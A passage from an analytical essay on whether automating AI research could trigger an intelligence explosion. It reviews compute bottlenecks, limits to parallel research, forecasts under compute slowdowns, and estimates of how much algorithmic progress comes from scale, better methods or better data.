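Before Whitfill and Wu's study, the argument relied mainly on evidence from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 estimate by Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that bottlenecks this tight would stop any software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

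In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson quotes this argument and replies that the ceiling it implies, about six times today's pace, is implausibly low. He argues that researchers with unlimited help could improve every part of the training process, design much better experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, while a washing-machine factory has fewer such options. His impression comes partly from talking to AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could still believe in the low ceiling.

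Davidson also doubts that economists' elasticity estimates apply to such large changes. Most come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and AI could raise it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks. This seems optimistic if testing a new way of working requires a series of long experiments.

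Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the number of experiments can grow even when compute does not. This does not help if experiments have to stay near the frontier, because the same improvement also makes the frontier model more capable, and the laboratory can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

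Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is a good argument against treating such experiments as strictly necessary, but it doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with more of them. The number of researchers also grew over the same period. Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter only at scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, whose advantage is large when training compute is high and relatively small when it is low.

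The formula also gives strange results when compute is cut sharply. With a ρ of −0.4, it implies that today's researchers would need almost 180,000 years to make a year's progress with a millionth of today's compute. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs used roughly that fraction a decade ago, and the field was progressing rapidly then. Ideas were probably easier to find, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, researchers with so little compute would turn to theory, small models and other methods that need few chips, and a formula with a fixed ρ doesn't account for that.

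The same problem affects the ceiling. The ratio of labour to compute is what matters in the formula, and cutting compute to a millionth of its level changes that ratio exactly as much as multiplying labour by a million. If the formula's result for the compute cut seems absurd, that is a reason to distrust its result for the labour increase too.

A different kind of model follows how discoveries affect later research. Let A be the stock of ideas, and suppose that compute and the number of researchers stay constant:

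dA/dt = kA^(c + d − h)

Here k is a constant, h measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, c measures how much past ideas increase what can be done with the available compute, and d measures how much past ideas improve AI researchers. If c + d is greater than h, discoveries come faster over time even without new chips. Nobody has measured d, and there is no good comparison in other fields, because discoveries in a field such as chemistry do not make its researchers more intelligent.

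This version has no ceiling because it multiplies compute and labour together, which assumes the disputed claim that the elasticity of substitution between them is one. But it does correct the impression that the ceiling is fixed. A ceiling calculated for today's algorithms limits how fast research can go now, and discoveries that let experiments need less compute may raise it later.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value within this range matters little until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. The table above suggests that it matters sooner, since with a thousand times the labour, the pace is 10 if ρ is −0.2 and 32 if ρ is 0. He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

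Davidson makes a good case against applying an estimate from manufacturing to AI research, but much of the case only gives reasons to distrust the existing estimates, which does not show that the right value is close to zero. Compute probably limits AI research less than capital limits a factory, but how much less is unknown, and Whitfill and Wu's two results are too far apart to settle it.

### Limits to working in parallel

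In the substitution formula, a laboratory that doubles both its labour and its experiment compute doubles its research effort. Its progress may not double, because two teams can end up doing the same work. Growth models account for this duplication by raising research effort to a power λ, which is below one when work overlaps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter". If λ were 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort would make progress only 5.7 times as fast.

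Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that a laboratory could reach any speed by adding enough labour and compute, as even a low λ would allow. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In Trammell's model, the useful research input is either the labour and equipment available or the amount that current tools can put to work at the same time, whichever is smaller.

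One reason for the limit is that some experiments have to follow others. If an improvement requires five rounds of one-week experiments, each building on the last, it will take five weeks. More chips would let the laboratory pursue other improvements at the same time, but finishing this one sooner would require faster chips or a way to combine the rounds.

The other reason is coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they can find different things to do and learn from each other's results. They have some advantages over people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. But copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

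The limit can rise as coordination tools improve. Trammell distinguishes three outcomes once AI has automated research. If the tools improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without causing it to keep rising.

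Hardly anyone has studied which of these is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, cheaper to train. This would show the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Until someone does this, estimates based on today's research teams may overstate what a very large AI workforce could do, even one with plenty of chips.

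### What if compute growth slows?

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast METR's time horizon on the assumption that labour cannot make up for compute at all. The time horizon is how long a person takes to do software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress:

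dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β)E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This growth rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate g, and a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%, then

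growth of time horizon = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon, because compute is used both to train larger models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms.

The formula requires γ to stay constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope, over about four orders of magnitude. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

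They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If γ falls as models grow, which the flattening may indicate, the delays would be even longer. METR has since measured time horizons doubling faster than every seven months, so the dates are probably too late, but the reasoning about a slowdown does not depend on them.

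The result that halving compute growth halves growth of the time horizon depends much more on leaving out labour. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, with an elasticity of substitution of one and a weight of about two thirds on labour. They assume that staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, as at OpenAI. Halving compute growth then slows growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But the same equation implies that if AI systems made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, the extra labour would offset most of the loss.

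*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, which introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will somewhat slow the growth in time horizons and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset this. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial amount of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed progress up again.

Growth in compute could plausibly slow. Epoch AI argues that industry-wide construction of AI computing capacity would have to accelerate for scaling to continue, although investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI's budget is still growing quickly, however. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. While budgets grow this quickly, laboratories have little opportunity to learn how much progress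 AI labour could produce without more chips.

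## How much algorithmic progress is left after controlling for compute?

Past models can partly substitute for that missing evidence. Developers have published hundreds of language models of different sizes and ages, so analysts can estimate how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older one. Most of these models predate useful AI help with research, so their rate of improvement is a baseline that progress with AI assistance has to exceed to count as a gain.

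### Estimating a residual

Analysts usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as the residual described earlier. In the simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues give, capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T:

C = A × T

An analyst who measures C and T can then calculate A as C/T, but only if capability is measured on a scale where doubling compute doubles capability when methods stay the same.

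Test results don't come on such a scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, built one from a scaling law, a formula for how a language model's prediction error falls as the model and its training text grow:

error = a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants to estimate from the data. Ho and colleagues let each model's effective size and effective amount of text grow exponentially with its publication date, so that a 2020 model performs like a larger model from 2016. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. If better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective text every 12, effective compute would double three times in two years, or once every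 8 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's prediction error on standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, while training compute grew about a millionfold. By these figures, training compute accounts for about 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation because their data show no gain of even 10,000-fold.

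The control for compute is also weaker than it looks. Separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute requires models that combine new methods with little compute, or old methods with a lot. Such models are scarce because developers tended to adopt new methods and increase compute at the same time. Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of their formula. The version they chose assumes that the benefit of extra compute stays the same over the years. This assumption matters a great deal, but the versions that let the benefit change fitted almost as well.

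Another assumption is that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, who worked on the slowdown forecast described above, objected that this could badly bias the result. If laboratories with the best methods also train the largest models, the estimate attributes to compute some of the gains from their better methods. If those laboratories instead train smaller models because they need less compute, the error goes the other way. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, concedes in the Epoch AI essay that the true growth rate might be as low as one-ninth of his estimate.

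### Why later estimates are higher

The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much of their effort into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. Prediction error reflects little of the improvement from post-training, so estimates for all of training rely on benchmark scores. Cunningham and colleagues cite one such estimate of 3.5-fold a year. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is tenfold.

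Ho gives good reasons to distrust his own number. The published pre-training estimates he collected range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars, and some trend lines drawn through a handful of models imply absurd rates such as 30,000-fold. He also points out that at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, although the two designs are fairly similar.

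In one of Ho's examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, released five years earlier, but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The difference corresponds to a gain of two- to fivefold a year. That gain can't be due to more training compute, though it could come from better data.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls once a model has attained it. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark index, the analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that each reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The post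 forecasts a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | About 3 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Epoch AI | All of training | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

Catching up can be much easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer that follows can copy published methods or train its model on a larger model's answers (distillation). Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for about 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT had to learn from. The compute needed to nearly match BERT therefore fell more than thirtyfold, but the best available model did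 not improve.

MIRI's method may also overestimate the rate. Outsiders have to estimate most models' training compute, and a model whose compute they underestimate is more likely to look like a record. As developers release more models, the record can fall partly by chance.

Progress at the frontier is how much better the largest new models are than models trained with the same compute and older methods would be. Testing this directly would require a laboratory to spend a frontier budget on an outdated design, so analysts extrapolate from smaller models. Catch-up rates are a poor way to judge whether research has sped up, because they can rise just because the leaders produce more that others can copy.

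### What made up the 22,000-fold gain?

A residual measures total algorithmic progress but doesn't identify the discoveries behind it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that total from individual improvements.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure the effect. In a small transformer, they swapped modern components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. These components included the method for tracking word order and the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

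Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying the separately measured gains would make the transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but a model that combined the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Presumably some of the changes fix the same weakness, so using them together adds little beyond using one.

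Estimates for other improvements come from the literature. Better datasets might give a threefold gain, mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, a twofold gain, and better ways of splitting text into pieces a gain of about 1.6-fold. Together these multiply to just under tenfold. That brings the total for small models to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

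The next experiments tested whether some gains grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, and measured how quickly the avoidable part of the error fell as training compute T increased:

LSTM error ∝ T^(−0.067)

transformer error ∝ T^(−0.093)

An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute T. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, grows as T^0.39, so it becomes about 2.4 times as large with ten times the compute. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a fairly high error and 29 times as efficient at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach. The advantage is about 77-fold when extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer.

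Most later improvements instead gave about the same gain at every scale tested. A transformer with its newer components replaced by older ones had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093.

The other improvement that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Under their rule, ten times the compute means a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 Chinchilla study found that both should grow at about the same rate, or roughly threefold each for the same increase in compute. The two rules perform similarly at the modest scales where Kaplan's team worked, but the imbalance under Kaplan's rule gets worse as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the resulting loss of efficiency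 from a formula, without training any models, and it is unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule.

They then extrapolated everything to a typical 2023 budget for notable models, about 10^22 operations.

| Improvement | Gain at the 2023 budget | Treated as growing with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | Yes |
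| Other improvements included | 2.6 times | No |
| All together | About 3,360 times | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, improvements they did not include, or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. The true gap is probably larger, because their reconstruction covers 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000 starting from 2014. An eight-month halving time over the full eleven years would give about 93,000, which is about 28 times the reconstructed total.

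The total is very uncertain because the experiments used several orders of magnitude less compute than the models they are meant to explain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860, even with the measured results at 10^16 operations held fixed. In their ICML 2026 abstract, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360, with scale-dependent improvements again accounting for close to 90%.

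Better tuning of LSTMs might also close some of their gap with transformers, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. However, other work suggests that scale matters even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. Their reconstruction assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with larger estimates. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 operations and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. In both studies, the gain grows with compute.

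The experiments are good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure at 2023 compute budgets. They also leave out recent work on reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that equates this work with a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

### When more compute looks like better research

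Measured algorithmic efficiency can keep rising without new discoveries, because the benefit of an old one can grow with compute. Suppose researchers had switched from LSTMs to transformers and then stopped inventing anything, while developers kept buying more chips. Each larger transformer would beat an LSTM trained with the same compute by a wider margin than the last. An analyst who compared the models with LSTMs and assumed C = A × T would find rising efficiency and wrongly attribute it to new research.

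Gundlach and colleagues calculate how large this effect could be. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but increasing amounts of compute, following the historical trend. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the analyst names the older method used for comparison.

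This probably affects the threefold estimate. In a separate calculation, Ho and colleagues modeled the transformer as a single improvement with a constant proportional effect on error. They estimated that it was worth a 7.2-fold saving in compute, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and attributed the remaining gains to steady progress over time. If the transformer's advantage kept growing after 2017, some of that apparently steady progress came from larger training runs. Ho and colleagues warned that their extrapolation ignores scale dependence.

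Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough compute to use them.

| Quality of algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Residual (C/T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |

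With compute at 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 leaves capability at 100. If compute then rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. The residual increases tenfold in this second step, although all the research happened in the first. An analyst who treats the residual as algorithmic progress would miss the breakthrough when it happened and later mistake the increase in compute for a breakthrough.

It would be equally wrong to credit the whole gain to compute. With the old algorithms, the same compute purchase would have raised capability only to 1,000, as the third row shows. Reaching 10,000 takes both the better algorithms and the extra compute, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. An analyst can, however, state how much efficiency improved at a particular amount of compute.

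Forethought estimates how much progress is left after controlling for compute, using figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency relative to LSTMs rose 21,400-fold when measured at compute budgets that grew over time, but 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. The doubling time lengthens from about 7 months to about 13, so roughly half the growth rate remains. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, without which progress would be far slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold between 2012 and 2023 at 10^16 operations, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give in ten years.

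Cunningham and colleagues consider the study conclusive evidence that C = A × T is the wrong model. This seems too strong, because the key figures come from such a long extrapolation and because another result they report suggests much faster progress at a fixed scale. That result is the 700-fold fall, mentioned earlier, in the training time needed to match GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain any of the fall. Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to algorithmic progress, although faster chips also shorten training time and better data may have helped.

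Progress over the past few years is also hard to explain by scale alone. In the February 2026 Epoch AI essay, Ho notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. A method that needs larger training runs cannot produce gains while those runs stay the same size. Ho thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### Would researchers find other methods on a fixed budget?

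Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that algorithmic progress would slow sharply if compute stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made those methods worth looking for. If compute were scarce, developers would have little reason to search for such methods and no way to confirm that they worked. If compute budgets stopped growing, researchers might instead look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that the search for new methods responds to which inputs are scarce.

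The reply is plausible, but it doesn't show that good small-scale methods remain undiscovered. It also fits the transformer imperfectly. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer was already far more efficient than an LSTM at the compute levels of 2017, and several times as efficient well below them. Researchers with a fixed budget would also have had good reason to adopt it, and growing budgets then increased its lead.

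Forethought argues that because algorithmic gains depend on scale, progress at constant compute could be slower or faster than past trends suggest. It could be slower because part of the past gain came from growing budgets. It could be faster because, if compute stopped growing in the future, laboratories would still have much larger training runs than researchers had a decade ago, and methods that only work at that scale may still be undiscovered. Large experiments also make such methods easier to recognise, because a method with a hundredfold advantage stands out even when researchers implement it badly. The pace of research at 10^18 operations may therefore be a poor guide to its pace if compute stops growing at 10^27.

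The two explanations imply different results if research effort moves to small training runs. If the best improvements need scale, efficiency at a fixed amount of compute will rise slowly however many people work on it. If researchers focused on larger runs only because budgets were growing, that efficiency should start to rise faster once they concentrate on small ones.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for efficiency estimates at several scales, which would be a good start. A laboratory could train models with each year's best methods at, say, 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 operations and compare the gains. This would show how strongly past improvements depended on scale, but not why. To explain that, researchers would also need to know how much effort went into each scale. A useful case would be a group whose compute stopped growing while its competitors' compute kept growing. If, at the group's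 scale, its methods began to improve faster than its competitors' methods, that would support the reply from directed research.

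## How much of the remainder is better data?

Algorithmic efficiency includes the effects of better data, so some of the progress left after subtracting compute may come from data instead of algorithms. The size of that share matters for judging AI assistance, because developers can buy some kinds of data, as they buy chips, while other kinds come from research.

### Six things called data

| Kind of data | How a developer gets it | Main cost |
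|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Finds it, mostly on the internet | Collection and storage |
| Filtered text | Makes it from raw text, through research | Researchers' time and experiments |
| Expert demonstrations | Buys them from specialists | Fees and wages |
| Model-written text | Makes it with its own models | Compute, and research into what to generate |
| Outputs of a stronger model | Buys or takes them from another developer, or uses its own larger model | Little, compared with training the stronger model |
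| Training environments with automatic scoring | Buys or builds them | Engineering, and compute to run the attempts |

A residual that controls only for compute does not distinguish among the six. If a company doubles its spending on expert demonstrations and its next model scores higher, measured algorithmic efficiency rises even though the company has discovered nothing. If its researchers instead find a better filter for text it already owns, the gain is a research result that AI systems may have helped produce.

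Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, tried to measure data quality separately from quantity. They corrupted training data to different degrees and added a quality term to the usual scaling law. Prediction error changed predictably with quality, and cleaner data allowed a smaller model to perform as well with less compute. Moderate corruption did fairly little harm. But random noise is a crude proxy for the flaws in real web pages, which may be accurate but repetitive or useless.

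### Has most of the progress come from data?

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that data accounts for much of what analysts call algorithmic progress. Millidge can name few recent algorithmic changes that had a large effect. The main ones are training on tasks with checkable answers and "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training. He thinks both depend heavily on data.

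His main example compares two open models, Llama 2 and Qwen3. Their designs and training procedures are practically identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on a larger collection that included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. The comparison doesn't hold compute constant, though, because training a model of the same size on more text takes more compute.

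Millidge also cites the Phi series as evidence that models have improved substantially at a fixed size and amount of compute. Spending on data also fits his view. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. This money pays doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers. The spending shows that developers value such data, but it doesn't show how much compute the data saves.

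Some of the gain may come from training on questions like those in the benchmarks. Qwen3 was trained on such questions, while Llama 2 probably retains more information from obscure text, such as forum posts from 2008, that benchmarks don't cover. Estimates based on benchmark scores will therefore tend to attribute more of the gain to data than estimates based on prediction error on ordinary text. Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence and that his case is "theoretically just vibes".

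The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues gives Millidge's view some support. In their estimates, most of the efficiency gain came from models needing less text, and a smaller part from their needing fewer parameters. But a model can need less text because the text is better or because its algorithm learns more from each page, and their formula can't distinguish the two. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls the result consistent with Millidge's argument but weak evidence for it. The confidence intervals are very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters.

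Better evidence would come from training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute, as Millidge proposed. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes such an experiment. The experimenters chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of recipe and collection, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

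The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 collection was OpenWebText, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe came from the model OLMo 2. The 2025 collection, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger part of the web and uses more sophisticated filtering.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving |
|---|---|
| New text collection | 12.0 times |
| New training recipe | 3.7 times |
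| Product of these two savings | 44 times |
| Both changes, measured together | About 15 times |

The first two figures are for a budget of 10^19 operations. The last is the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, compounded over six years. The experimenters describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains overlap considerably when measured in compute, since the joint saving is only a third of the product of the two separate savings.

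This overlap weakens the claim that progress came mostly from data. Crediting the new collection with its full 12-fold saving leaves only about 1.25-fold for the recipe, but crediting the recipe with its full 3.7-fold saving leaves about fourfold for the collection, which makes the two contributions nearly equal.

The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText on these tests. It might well have done better on a test of programming or law.

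The result may also change with scale. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from careful filtering. A large model can learn from far more text. If a strict filter leaves too little, the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times, which can be worse than training on more pages of lower quality. Many improvements in model design made large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments. The experiment also left out synthetic text, expert demonstrations and post-training, so it doesn't test the kinds of data that Millidge considers most important today.

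### Progress with the data held fixed

Contests in which everyone trains on the same text offer another way to separate data from algorithms. Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), analysed the NanoGPT speedrun, whose contestants train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible, each using the same web text and eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model may use at most about 124 million parameters per token, the small piece of text that a model processes at a time.

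A run might be faster because it needs fewer operations or only because it uses the chips better. Gundlach had AI systems estimate the operations behind each record. Almost all of the speedup came from needing fewer operations, and other software improvements contributed only a factor of about 1.1.

The total gain was roughly 30-fold. Gundlach spread it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year (30^(1/7) ≈ 1.6). The contest began only in 2024, but it started from a GPT-2-style model, so contestants could use improvements that others had found since 2019. If contestants had discovered all the improvements themselves in two years, the rate would be about 5.5-fold a year.

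Contestants can also tune a model for one target in ways useless elsewhere. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said some of the innovations are unlikely to work at larger scales. This may be why the contest shows a 30-fold gain, while the public recipes in the experiment above improved only 3.7-fold over six years on the same data. The contest also does not capture methods whose advantage grows with scale, so 1.6-fold could be too low for frontier models even if it is too high for ordinary small ones.

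Gundlach estimates that including better data would multiply the total gain by about ten, to 300-fold, or around 2.2-fold a year. He relies on attempts by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, to reproduce GPT-2 with newer text. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, by training on under 30 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 100 billion for the original. Matching the smallest GPT-2 model took about a tenth as many tokens as the original.

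These comparisons made Gundlach more sceptical of Millidge's view. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times and probably chose a poor balance between model size and amount of text. It might have saved much of the compute by using more text of similar quality and a better balance. Gundlach guesses that data quality alone accounted for a two- to fourfold gain, though he finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems.

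But repetition probably doesn't explain the 12-fold gain in the recipe-and-data experiment. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with 10^19 operations should train on about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion, so it wouldn't need to repeat any text. The experimenters also chose the best balance of model size and amount of text for each combination. At that scale and on those benchmarks, text quality seems to matter more than Gundlach's guess implies.

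A contest can instead fix the amount of text and let compute grow. ScatterAI's *NanoGPT Researchers Achieve 10x Data Efficiency Gain* (2026) describes NanoGPT Slowrun, a project that claims to match a model's quality with a tenth of the text when compute is unlimited. This is a newsletter's summary of an early result, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, developers can partly make up for scarce text by using more compute. That would ease a data bottleneck without raising algorithmic efficiency, which measures only savings in compute.

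### Can checkable tasks replace text?

Villalobos and colleagues have forecast that developers will run short of public text around 2028. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* similarly warns that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Better filters postpone the shortage by getting more out of each page, but they only select from what people have already written.

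Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: too little text (quantity), text that demonstrates a skill badly (quality), and no examples of the skill at all (coverage). Forethought thinks limits on quantity and quality already reduce the benefit of larger pre-training runs. It argues that a shortage of high-quality text held progress back in 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, kept up the overall pace.

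*RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, suggests how much reinforcement learning can contribute. It claims that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the pre-trained base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all the gains over 18 months came from later training. If so, OpenAI made large advances without a new pre-training run. But it also greatly increased the compute for that later training, so the gains did not come from the training tasks alone.

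Mathematics and programming suit this approach because a program can check an attempt in seconds, so nobody has to write an example solution for each task. Millidge points out that the method began to work once language models could succeed some of the time, because a model that always fails gets no useful feedback. Models acquired that starting ability largely from text, so text is still necessary even when tasks are checkable.

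In other fields, feedback can be slow, noisy or expensive. A biologist may wait weeks for an experiment and still get an ambiguous result. Some office work is easier to simulate, and developers already pay for replicas of websites such as Airbnb and Amazon where models can practise. Forethought also mentions a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

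Training data is easier to get for some parts of AI research than for others. An agent can change a training method and measure whether the model improves, but there is much less data that demonstrates good judgement about which project to pursue. If training on one kind of task helps only a little with others, developers may have to build training environments for most parts of the research process.

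Expert demonstrations have another limit, which Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling". Experts can show a model how they work, but not how to work better than any human. Checkable tasks can take a model past this ceiling, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and verify the answer than to solve it. Forethought still expects data quality to improve more slowly above the ceiling. But it notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the ceiling's effect is probably small.

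### When one model inherits another's compute

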